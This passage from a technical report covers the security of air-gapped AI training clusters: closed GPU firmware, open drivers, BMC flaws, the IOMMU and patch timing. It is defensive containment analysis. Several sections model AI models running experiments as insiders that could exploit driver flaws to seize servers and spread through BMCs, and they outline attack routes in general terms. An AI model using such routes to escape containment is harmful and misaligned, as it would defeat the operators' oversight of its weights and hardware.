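Reliability is a bigger obstacle. One user with a different version of the V100 reported crashes and invalid results at the higher clock, but none at the normal one. InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Says It Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You*, which examined the code of version 0.1, found that the higher clock is on by default and applies to every V100 in the server. The driver lowers it automatically only after a fault, when the job has already failed. An operator should set the normal clock before doing anything else, because a training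 run that continues with corrupted numbers can do more harm than one that stops.

The project lists support for nine GPU generations, from Maxwell to Rubin. For most of them, its developers had only compared the Rust code with NVIDIA's machine code in a CPU emulator. This helps find translation errors, since both should produce the same output from the same input, but it does not show how a real GPU will respond.

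Turing and later GPUs also need NVIDIA's signed GSP firmware, which nvdriver takes from the official 580 package. In the first two days, testers reported that this firmware never started on one Turing card and one Ada card (the GeForce 40 series generation). *nvdriver* (Langner, 2026) then reported short, successful CUDA tests on three consumer cards, an RTX 3090, an RTX 4060 and a laptop RTX 3050 Ti. No published test covers an H100 or a B200, and a test on one person's desktop shows little about how a driver behaves across thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange data.

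Hartford's driver requires exactly version 580.178.04 of NVIDIA's closed user-space libraries. If NVIDIA fixes a security flaw in those libraries, users have to wait until the project supports the newer version or adapt the code themselves. NVIDIA is also unlikely to investigate crashes. Langner reports that the developer told one user the driver was not ready for everyday work.

HardverFokusz.hu reports that Hartford calls nvdriver a "clean-room" implementation. Normally this means that one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original writes the new code from that specification. The article does not explain how the project kept these steps apart when an AI model helped with the reverse engineering. The driver licence's ban on reverse engineering may also apply, and nvdriver removes the licence check for sharing a GPU between virtual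 machines. A company that buys from NVIDIA should ask its lawyers before running nvdriver.

An isolated operator can at least compile nvdriver from source, and had to with version 0.1, which came without binaries. The operator would still have to review who contributes. Linuxiac reports that Hartford is looking for co-maintainers. In 2024 an attacker who had spent years working to become a co-maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression program on most Linux systems, put a backdoor into it. Nearly everything in that project was public too, but the backdoor reached some test versions of Linux distributions before a developer investigating slightly slow logins found it.

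For H100s and B200s, NVIDIA's own open module is the better choice today, since it is readable, supported and far better tested. Hartford's project matters more as evidence that a small team with AI can now reverse engineer a large driver. Vendors can no longer count on the amount of work to deter people from replacing closed host software, although more labour does not help anyone get past a signature check on the GPU.

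### Closed and published CUDA libraries

NVIDIA has published the source code for some of the libraries above the kernel module. Operators can read and compile NCCL, which exchanges data between GPUs during training, and the C++ part of CUTLASS, a collection of building blocks for matrix multiplication. The CUDA driver library, cuBLAS and most of cuDNN, which supplies standard neural-network operations, remain closed.

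An operator can avoid cuBLAS and cuDNN by writing its own kernels. (Here a kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, not the operating system's kernel.) It can start from CUTLASS or from Triton, an open-source language in which many AI developers already write kernels. The operator then knows which calculation it has requested and how the program divides up the work. It no longer has to trust cuBLAS, which contains many precompiled kernels and chooses among them at run time by rules that NVIDIA does not publish.

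The usual reason not to replace a closed library is speed. Suppose matrix multiplication takes up 80% of a training run and the operator's own version is 10% slower than NVIDIA's cuBLAS. The run then takes 0.2 + 0.8/0.9, or about 1.09 times as long, so a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need almost 900 more to keep the same schedule. Specialists can often match cuBLAS for the few matrix sizes that one model uses, but they have to repeat much of the work for each new GPU generation.

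The operator's kernels also still pass through closed software on their way to the GPU.

1. A compiler turns the source into PTX, an instruction set that NVIDIA documents. Open-source compilers can do this. Clang does it for CUDA C++, and Triton uses the same underlying project, LLVM.
2. NVIDIA's closed program ptxas translates PTX into the machine code of a particular GPU generation. NVIDIA lists the names of the machine instructions but does not publish how they are encoded.
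3. The closed CUDA driver library loads the machine code and starts it. If a program contains only PTX, this library also does the translation in step 2, with a compiler of its own.

A malicious ptxas could insert instructions that appear nowhere in the source. Operators can reduce this risk by running ptxas once on a separate machine that holds no weights, then approving and storing the machine code it produces. This fits the SL5 draft's rule that accelerators may run only signed code. Any inserted instructions would then have to be in the stored code, where analysts could look for them, though without full documentation.

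Replacing the CUDA driver library itself is harder. NVK, an open driver for the graphics and computing interface Vulkan, has its own compiler for NVIDIA's machine code and runs on Nouveau. Programs such as llama.cpp can use Vulkan instead of CUDA, so a small model can run on some NVIDIA GPUs without closed code on the server's CPU. *Open-source Vulkan driver NVK gains experimental DLSS support* (James, 2026) reports that NVK can also load some precompiled CUDA kernels, if they include code that suits the GPU. The developers added this for image upscaling in games. Training across many servers needs much more, including fast transfers between GPUs and support in the main AI frameworks.

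Operators who need the speed of cuBLAS could keep it and check its answers with a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose cuBLAS multiplies two matrices, A and B, and returns C. The operator picks a vector x of random zeros and ones and compares A(Bx) with Cx. The two are always equal if C is correct, but they differ at least half the time if C is wrong, so checking with 20 independently chosen vectors would miss an error less than once in a million times.

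For square matrices with 8,192 rows, 20 of these checks need less than 1% of the arithmetic in the original multiplication. GPUs round their results, so the operator has to allow for small differences, and a careful attacker could hide a small change among them. The check also has to run on code and hardware that the attacker does not control. It can still catch large errors in a library that nobody outside NVIDIA can read, and it would work for spot checks on a second type of hardware.

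### AMD and chips designed by their operator

AMD publishes more of its software than NVIDIA does. AMD's kernel driver, amdgpu, is part of the Linux kernel. ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, includes open-source libraries for matrix multiplication, neural networks and communication between GPUs. AMD also documents the machine instructions of its data-centre GPUs, and the LLVM compiler produces them directly, so compilation has no closed stage like NVIDIA's ptxas.

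An operator can therefore read and rebuild almost everything that runs on the server's CPU in an AMD system. One exception is that AITER, a collection of AMD's fastest kernels for AI, has included some kernels only in compiled form. An operator who buys AMD hardware for its openness should check which kernels their models use, because a framework may select a compiled-only one automatically.

AMD's GPU firmware is also closed. Separate programs start the chip, schedule its work, move its data and manage its power, and a security processor checks AMD's signature on each one before it runs. AMD's driver includes more of the hardware-specific code than NVIDIA's open modules do, so it shows more about how the GPU works. But operators cannot load their own corrected firmware on either company's GPUs, and hostile firmware could reach the model's weights on both.

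Developers who switch from Nvidia to AMD have to adapt and retune their CUDA code, and a team with years of experience on one platform will take time to become as good at finding faults on the other. An operator that already has 10,000 H100s is unlikely to replace them just to get a matrix library whose source code it can read. The argument for AMD is strongest for an operator that is choosing hardware for a new cluster and runs few models.

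A company that designs its own accelerators, as Google does with its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon with its Trainium chips, can have the firmware's source code and control the signing key. It can then fix a flaw and sign the repair on the same day. Designing the accelerator also resolves the conflict in the SL5 draft between SA-20's call for custom components and the rule on manufacturer-signed firmware, because the operator is the manufacturer.

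These chips can still contain parts from other suppliers, such as the circuits that connect them to memory and the network, and those parts may come with closed firmware. Another company also has to manufacture the chips. Designing an accelerator takes years and a large budget, so only the biggest operators can realistically do it. An AI developer that rents TPUs or Trainium chips has to trust closed firmware from Google or Amazon, much as NVIDIA's customers have to trust NVIDIA's.

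### Network cards

NVIDIA's ConnectX network cards accept only firmware signed by NVIDIA, and no open replacement firmware exists for them. Other hardware could do part of their job. For example, Corundum is an open-source network card design that runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. It supports links of up to 100 gigabits per second, compared with up to 400 for a ConnectX-7.

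A fourfold loss in network speed would leave many of the GPUs in a training cluster waiting for data. An open card would make more sense at the edge of the cluster, where the SL5 draft calls for a low limit on outgoing data anyway. It could perform the kind of checks that Petrie and Aarne suggest for a modified network card. The FPGA's manufacturer would still supply closed parts, usually including the software that turns the design into a chip configuration.

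### Management controllers and OpenBMC

The BMC's firmware is more likely to be replaceable than the GPU's. OpenBMC is a version of Linux for these controllers. The Linux Foundation has hosted it since 2018, with Facebook, Google, IBM, Intel and Microsoft as founding members. IBM uses OpenBMC on its Power servers, and NVIDIA publishes its own version, on which it builds the management software for its GB200-class systems. AMI, whose closed firmware contained the 18 flaws described earlier, now also sells a product based on OpenBMC.

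An operator with the source code can remove unneeded functions, such as the remote keyboard and screen, and can repair a flaw like Supermicro's without waiting for the server maker.

An operator cannot install the public version of OpenBMC on just any board. The firmware must be configured for the way the board connects its sensors, fans and power supplies, and switching on the power in the wrong order could damage hardware. Server makers often do not publish these details, and they add closed programs to their version of OpenBMC. Many also use secure boot on the BMC, so that it rejects any image without the maker's signature.

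An operator can best deal with this before the purchase, by requiring the complete source for the board's firmware and the ability to install its own signing key. Otherwise, "based on OpenBMC" may mean only that the operator can read most of a program similar to the one on its servers. The supplier may still refuse to support a machine with altered firmware, so the contract should also cover support for such machines.

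Open code does not remove faults in the controller chip. In 2019 researchers disclosed that two widely used generations of ASPEED BMC chips could let a server's main processor read and write the BMC's memory. Servers running OpenBMC were vulnerable, as were those running closed firmware. A firmware update could turn off the dangerous functions, and OpenBMC users could confirm for themselves that it did.

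### Roots of trust and Caliptra

Caliptra, the open-source root of trust that NCC Group reviewed, could provide an open design for the part of a chip where secure boot begins. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced it in 2022. Several companies can review and fix this shared design instead of each keeping its own design secret.

Caliptra's own firmware must be signed by the chip's vendor and can also require the owner's signature, an option that current GPUs do not offer. When both are required, a stolen vendor key would not be enough to replace that firmware without the owner's key. The chip maker decides how far this protection extends to the rest of the chip's firmware, so a GPU with Caliptra could still run a closed resource manager that only the vendor signs.

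An operator cannot add Caliptra to a chip it already owns. The H100 starts from NVIDIA's own FSP, although NVIDIA helped found the Caliptra project. Even if a chip includes Caliptra, a buyer cannot rebuild the silicon to compare it with the published design, and would have to rely on the manufacturer or on a laboratory that takes sample chips apart and examines them.

An operator with a cluster of current NVIDIA GPUs can therefore realistically replace only the kernel module, some of the arithmetic libraries and perhaps the BMC firmware.

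| Layer | Can an operator of current NVIDIA GPUs replace it today? | Remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel module | Yes, with NVIDIA's open modules; Nova cannot yet run CUDA, and nvdriver is experimental | Nova is unfinished; nvdriver has little testing and no vendor support |
| GSP-RM, other GPU firmware and VBIOS | No | NVIDIA's signature; missing hardware documentation |
| cuBLAS and cuDNN | Yes, for selected operations | Specialist work; possible loss of speed |
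| NCCL | Yes, an operator can compile or change the published source | Cost of reviewing each release |
| ptxas | Not for CUDA training | NVIDIA does not document how machine instructions are encoded |
| CUDA driver library | Only for small workloads through Vulkan | Lost speed; no practical route for large training runs |
| ConnectX firmware | No | NVIDIA's signature; open cards are much slower |
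| BMC firmware | On some servers | The server maker's signature and board-specific code |
| GPU root of trust | No | It is fixed in the chip |

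## Patching and containment inside an air gap

Operators of current NVIDIA GPUs can't replace most of the closed code, so their remaining option is to limit the damage if some of it turns out to be hostile or flawed.

### What an air gap stops and what it leaves

An air gap blocks remote commands and theft over the network, whatever the closed code contains, but only while the gap is complete. One maintenance laptop with a mobile connection could break the gap.

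Hostile code can also do harm without a connection to an outside network. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, reached the isolated control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on a USB drive. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until some of them broke, while the staff saw normal readings. Some of its files had valid signatures, made with keys stolen from two hardware companies.

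In an AI cluster, the equivalent would be firmware that corrupts a small share of the calculations after a certain date, or whenever a certain model runs. An air gap doesn't protect against this or against accidental bugs. The Blackwell fault that NVIDIA fixed in R615 could produce the same wrong results in an isolated cluster as in a connected one, and an isolated operator would probably get the fix later.

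The servers inside an air gap are still networked to each other, and thousands of them usually run the same firmware, so an attack that works on one is likely to work on the next. Dividing the cluster into compartments, as the SL5 draft does with its Weight Enclaves, limits how far an attack can spread. But if staff carry the same update into every enclave in the same week, a malicious update reaches them all without crossing any network link. Updating one enclave some weeks before the others would reduce that risk.

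An air gap is weakest against people and programs already inside it. An engineer who is allowed to carry drives in and out can take out data that could not leave over the network. Researchers run their own code on the GPUs, and AI models in the outer network can do the same under the SL5 draft. Any of them could try to exploit a flaw in the driver or firmware, so the operator also needs barriers inside the air gap.

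### The IOMMU

The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) checks the accesses that GPUs and network cards make to the server's memory. When a driver prepares a transfer, the operating system adds the relevant memory pages to a table for that device. The IOMMU looks up each address the device uses and blocks the access if the table has no entry for it. After the transfer, the operating system removes those entries.

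This would have helped with the GSP that kept running after Nova had stopped. With the old entries gone from the table, the IOMMU would have blocked the GSP's access.

IOMMU protection has limits even when it works properly. The IOMMU grants access by the page, usually 4 kilobytes, so if a buffer fills only half a page, the device can also reach whatever is in the other half. The GPU must have access to the buffers that weights and training data pass through, and the IOMMU can't check whether the GPU uses them correctly or harmfully. It also protects only the server's memory, not the GPU's own memory, which holds the weights for most of training.

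Many training clusters weaken the IOMMU's protection for speed. Linux has a pass-through mode that gives devices access to all of the server's memory. Data can also go straight from a GPU to a network card on the same PCIe switch without passing through the IOMMU. A PCIe feature called Access Control Services can force this traffic through the IOMMU, but it slows the transfers that training depends on, so operators often turn it off. An operator who is worried about hostile firmware should measure the slowdown before accepting the usual settings.

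The BMC can also threaten the server's memory. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a talk by the founder of the security company runZero, describes an older HPE controller with a 16-megabyte window through which the BMC can read and write that memory without the operating system detecting it. According to Moore, the right IOMMU settings can block such access, but a BMC can also change start-up settings and may be able to turn the IOMMU off at the next restart. The operator should therefore have each server confirm that its IOMMU is on before the server receives any weights.

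### Management networks

Operators often connect their BMCs to a separate management network that only administrators can reach. Restricting access is especially important in AI clusters, which can join thousands of servers through shared management networks, according to InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise*. Someone who takes over one BMC may have a route to all the others.

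Some BMCs have their own network port, while others share the server's port, along with its cable and switch port. Moore found that the same hardware often supports both arrangements and that an administrator can change between them with a command to the BMC. A network diagram may therefore show a separation that someone has since removed. Switches can help by refusing management traffic on the ports that belong to the training network.

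Even when a BMC has a dedicated port, its server can still reach it through connections inside the machine. On many models, a program with full control of the operating system can use these connections to add a BMC account or change a password without logging in to the BMC. Attackers who have taken over a server can then use its BMC to reach the management network. runZero warns that the flaws described in Moore's research may let attackers get around network separation.

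Moore also found that attackers could have got into 29.2% of about 130,000 management devices on internal corporate networks without a valid password, compared with 22.9% of about 125,000 on the public internet. Counting only weaknesses known before this research, the shares were 8.3% and 2.0%. Part of the gap may be because owners had already fixed or removed the worst devices on the internet. The internal networks belonged to ordinary companies, many with old equipment, so a new AI cluster would probably do better. runZero also sells software for finding such devices. Still, the figures suggest that people maintain equipment less carefully when they believe nobody can reach it, and operators of an air-gapped cluster could easily make the same mistake.

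TechSpot reports that Moore recommends blocking each server's access to its own BMC and isolating each BMC's network port, instead of putting many BMCs on one shared network. An operator can isolate the ports with switch rules that let each BMC exchange data only with the administrators' gateway. These rules disrupt little, because BMCs rarely need to communicate with one another.

Open firmware doesn't remove the need for these measures. The affected products include OpenBMC and a version of it from NVIDIA.

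### AMI's BMC flaw

CVE-2024-54085, a 2025 flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, received the maximum severity score of 10.0. The BMC accepted some requests without a login if they appeared to come from its own server. Attackers could fake that origin in a web request header and gain full administrative control.

Eclypsium found the flaw while examining AMI's fix for an earlier one, according to GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns*. The earlier flaw, from 2023, also let attackers bypass the login. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* reported that it was unclear whether AMI's fix had been incomplete or the second flaw was new.

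AMI supplies its firmware to server makers, who adapt it to their own boards. A fix from AMI therefore doesn't protect a server until the server's maker releases its own version of the fix.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since AMI's fix |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | AMI releases its fix | 0 |
| 18 March | Eclypsium publishes the flaw | 7 |
| 20 March | HPE releases an update for its Cray XD670, a server for AI and scientific computing | 9 |
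| 17 April | Lenovo releases its update | 37 |
| 25 June | CISA lists the flaw as exploited | 106 |
| 16 July | Deadline for US federal agencies to act | 127 |

Asus was also slow. CISO2CISO reports that Asus's updates for four motherboards were dated between 12 and 28 March but seem to have appeared on the company's site only in late April. According to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the flaw affects AMI versions 12 to 12.6 and 13 to 13.4. Server makers may number their releases differently, so an operator may need to ask the maker which releases contain the fix.

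Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that CISA had added a BMC flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities for the first time. The company had found more than 1,000 possibly vulnerable controllers on the internet, but said many more could be attacked by someone already on the local network.

An isolated management network would have kept out attackers from the internet. But Eclypsium warned that attackers could also exploit the flaw through the interface between a server and its own BMC (The Hacker News, 2025). If a researcher's program, or a model running an experiment, gained full control of one server by exploiting a flaw in the GPU driver, the air gap would not stop it from taking over that server's BMC without a password and, if the switches allowed it, attacking every other vulnerable BMC in the cluster.

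The damage could be worse than in a connected data centre. Eclypsium described attackers sending commands to all the controllers on a management network, making the servers restart repeatedly without their owners being able to stop them. The attackers could also change voltages and destroy hardware. An isolated operator would have to bring in clean firmware or replacement boards through the same controls as everything else.

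The attacker's route inside the cluster still has more steps than the route over the internet, so an operator can reasonably treat the flaw as less urgent than its score would normally warrant. How much less depends on who can run code on the servers and whether the BMCs can reach each other. If only one trusted team can run code and the switches block traffic between the BMCs, the fix could wait for the next regular import. In a shared research cluster with a flat management network, the operator should install the fix as soon as the server maker releases it.

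Patching late is also risky because an update may not remove an attacker who is already in the controller. Moore describes iLOBleed, a malicious implant that researchers found in HPE controllers in 2021, which faked the installation of new firmware and remained in place. If an operator suspects that someone has already used a flaw, staff should rewrite the BMC's flash chip from outside and not trust the version number the BMC shows afterwards.

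### Ninety-eight flaws in one bulletin

On 30 September 2026 NVIDIA published a security bulletin listing 98 flaws in its GPU display driver package, which is also used for data-centre GPUs. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA rated 63 of them high and 35 medium. They affected several parts of the package, including the Windows and Linux kernel modules and the firmware. Including flaws in vGPU, NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU between virtual machines, the total was 114, and at least one vGPU flaw was critical. Many of the flaws were common memory errors, such as reading beyond the end of a buffer or using memory after releasing it.

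Earlier bulletins listed far fewer flaws. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counted 14 in May 2026, including those in vGPU, and Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) counted 15. *Security Bulletin* (2025), an unofficial index of NVIDIA's bulletins, lists six for October 2025. The September total was about eight times the May total and 19 times the October 2025 total.

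Security NEXT gives no reason for the jump. The software is unlikely to have become eight times worse in four months, so NVIDIA or outside researchers probably searched harder, or NVIDIA began to separately count flaws that it would once have grouped together.

AI may well have made vulnerabilities easier to find. In one month, Moore and colleagues used language models to examine 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors. They confirmed 123 findings, 23 of them critical or high severity, after discarding many false leads. NVIDIA has its own driver's source code, so it could search with less effort. If AI explains the long bulletins, they will continue for a while, and attackers can use the same tools on the older versions that an isolated operator still runs.

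All the flaws in the May bulletin required local access, so an attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. Cybersecurity Help rated them all low. The worst, CVE-2026-24187, still scored 8.8 out of 10 because it could let such a program run code with higher privileges. Ratings like these don't account for an air gap, which doesn't protect against an attacker who is already running programs inside it.

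An operator of isolated GPU servers for a financial company asked on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, whether patching was mandatory in a closed network if the flaw needed local access. The answer depends on who can run programs on the servers. Delaying the patch adds little risk if a server runs one fixed program for one trusted team, since an attacker would first need some other way in. But if many people share the GPUs, or models write and run their own code, a flaw of this kind could give an ordinary account full control of the server.

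An isolated site can quickly lose track of its driver versions. The operator's inventory showed servers running five versions from three series, one of them from 2023, and the operator could not tell which ones already had the fix. Dell had told the operator to ask NVIDIA directly, but the operator had no support contract with NVIDIA.

### Updates that depend on other updates

An operator who skips several firmware releases can't always update directly to the newest one. NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* for the DGX B200 explains that the VBIOS's internal data structures changed, so a direct update from a version before 97.00.5E to one after 97.00.7C might fail. The operator must first install a version between the two, restart the server, and then install the latest.

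A cluster frozen before 97.00.5E therefore needs two GPU packages for its next update. If staff carry in only the newest package, they may not discover the problem until they have stopped the servers. Before each import, someone should work out the whole update path from the installed version to the new one and check that the drive contains every package required.

Other parts of the server have to follow a certain order as well.

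1. Staff stop all work on the GPUs. Even the usual command for showing their status can block the VBIOS update, and a heavy load on the server can leave a component unusable.
2. They update the BMC and restart it, then update the motherboard's other parts.
3. They update the GPU tray, with the intermediate version first if the server needs it.
4. They switch the server off and disconnect all its power supplies for five to six minutes.
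5. They update the network cards, and finally the drives and the security chip that stores the server's keys. Updating the drives and the security chip through the BMC requires at least BMC version 25.12.11 and BIOS version 1.7.8.

In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, staff would do this on 1,250 servers, though they can work on many at once and disconnect the power with remotely controlled outlets. NVIDIA also warns that the tool for network cards will report an error for one internal device, and that this is normal. Staff inside the gap should have the guide with them, or they may spend a day investigating that error.

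In a GB200 or GB300 rack, 72 GPUs work as one system, and their firmware has to match. NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* calls the approved combination a "recipe" and says installation will succeed on all devices only if the operator follows the latest one. It lists ten kinds of package, for the compute trays, network cards, switch trays and power shelves. NVIDIA's larger DGX SuperPOD systems use different packages from the standard GB200 design, so an import team could easily bring the wrong set.

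These dependencies complicate freezing, because a later update may need several intermediate steps that nobody at the site has tested. As a precaution, an operator can use NVIDIA's dry run on one tray inside the air gap before stopping the rest. The dry run shows what an update would change on each device without installing anything.

### End of support

Even a well-run import process depends on the vendor still producing fixes, and NVIDIA maintains only some driver series at a time. OSG (2026), a consortium that coordinates shared computing for US researchers, lists R535, R580 and R595 as the Linux series in the May 2026 bulletin. The financial company's operator also had H100s on version 575.57.08, whose series is not on the list. R575 could still be vulnerable. NVIDIA had probably stopped maintaining it, in which case the operator would have to move to another series to get fixes.

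NVIDIA supports its long-term data-centre series for three years. R535 first appeared in mid-2023, so its support should have ended around the middle of 2026. An operator who had stayed on R535 for stability would probably have to move to R580 to get the September fixes, and that move would also change the GSP firmware and CUDA driver library.

Hardware support lasts longer, but it also ends. NVIDIA delivered the May fixes for Maxwell, Pascal and Volta GPUs in a separate driver, version 582.53 for older GeForce cards, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users*. Those updates are due to end after 2028. When newer GPUs lose support, their owners may still be able to repair the open kernel module, but not the signed firmware.

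BMC firmware depends on support from both the firmware supplier, such as AMI, and the server maker. If AMI fixes a flaw but the server maker no longer supports the board, the operator never gets an update to install. The purchase contract should therefore require the server maker to provide security updates for as long as the operator plans to use the cluster. When support ends, the operator can move the old servers to fixed jobs run by a trusted team, where most local flaws matter less.

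### How long a fix waits

Suppose an operator imports updates every 90 days and tests them for 21 days before installing them everywhere. If a vendor may release a fix on any day between two imports, the fix waits an average of 45 days for the next import and then 21 days for testing, or 66 days in all. A fix released just after an import waits 111 days.

Monthly imports cut the average wait for an import to 15 days and the total wait to 36. Tripling the number of imports reduces the total wait by less than half because testing still takes 21 days.

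| Import schedule | Testing time | Average wait | Longest wait | Days of testing per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 90 days | 21 days | 66 days | 111 days | 84 |
| Every 30 days | 21 days | 36 days | 51 days | 252 |
| Every 30 days | 7 days | 22 days | 37 days | 84 |

The second schedule would keep the operator's test servers busy for about 70% of the year. The third does no more testing in total than the first, but divides it into shorter rounds and cuts the average wait by two-thirds. Shorter rounds are reasonable if each import changes less, but they would miss a fault that appears only after two weeks of continuous training.

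Lenovo took 37 days to release its version of AMI's fix. With quarterly imports and 21 days of testing, the operator of an isolated Lenovo cluster would on average have installed it 103 days after AMI's release, only three days before CISA listed the flaw as exploited. Monthly imports would have cut the average to 73 days. CISA gave federal agencies 21 days from the listing to act, so an agency with an isolated cluster and the same testing period would have had to import the fix on the day of the listing.

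The averages assume that fixes appear at random times. Importing soon after NVIDIA publishes a bulletin, instead of on a fixed date, would reduce the wait for those fixes to little more than the testing time. It would not help much with the many other suppliers, who publish on their own schedules. If the operator also had an urgent route for importing a single important fix within two days and testing it for five, that fix would wait a week under any of the three schedules.

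### Frequent imports or a frozen version

Some operators would prefer to test one set of versions thoroughly and then leave it alone. Every import gives an attacker another chance to get something in, and with closed code the operator can't read what has changed. Updates also fail, take GPUs out of use, and may change the results of a training run halfway through. Most of the known flaws need local access, so an operator with few users may think that patching is riskier than leaving the flaws in place.

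Freezing protects against hostile updates that arrive later, but waiting a few weeks before each import protects much less. SolarWinds customers began to receive the backdoor in late March 2020, and FireEye did not detect an intrusion until November, so a delay of 66 or even 111 days would not have kept it out. A delay is more useful against updates that fail visibly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and anyone who had waited a day would have avoided it.

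A frozen version becomes easier to attack over time, because each bulletin shows attackers roughly where to look and they can compare the old and new binaries to work out the details. In September 2026, the number of published flaws in a frozen cluster rose overnight by up to 98, depending on its driver version and operating system. The operator would also miss fixes for bugs that produce wrong results, which matter even if there are no attackers. When the operator finally has to update, perhaps because support has ended, the change will be larger and harder to test.

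NIST's security guidance for high-performance computing touches on this. It covers supercomputers and similar systems, including those that train AI models. NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026) announced the final version, SP 800-234, on 4 May 2026. The overlay starts from the moderate set of controls in NIST's general catalogue and adapts 60 of them to these systems. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), from NIST, NASA, the national laboratories and several universities, describe it as practical guidance that takes account of performance and that organisations can adapt further.

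The public draft from a year earlier, NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), is more specific about patching. It doesn't set a number of days, but it accepts that vendors' schedules may limit an organisation, that some jobs run for longer than the time it normally allows for applying a patch, and that a full-size test system is often impractical. All three points apply to an isolated AI cluster. However, a training job that saves its progress regularly can stop for an update and continue later, so training is a weaker excuse for delay than some other long calculations.

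The draft is written for supercomputers on an organisation's wider network, and it recommends data-transfer systems over portable drives. It is based on moderate controls, whereas the SL5 draft is aimed at defending against the most capable state attackers. An operator of an isolated cluster can use the supercomputer draft's advice on testing and on separate paths for administrators, but cannot rely on it to decide how often to open the air gap.

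*Pragmatic Security Audits*, by Dessouky and Stradling, engineers from HPE and Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends scanning supercomputers with standard tools, ranking the flaws by risk and fixing the most dangerous first. The operator of an isolated cluster could set similar priorities for each layer. Fixes to the BMC and the open kernel module should go in quickly, because an attacker inside can use flaws in either to take over servers, and the operator can often rebuild the module without changing the closed parts. The operator can update GPU firmware and the CUDA libraries together, in matched versions, on a regular schedule, unless a bulletin describes a flaw that the cluster's own users could exploit. Power-supply and drive firmware can usually wait until the servers are off for another reason.
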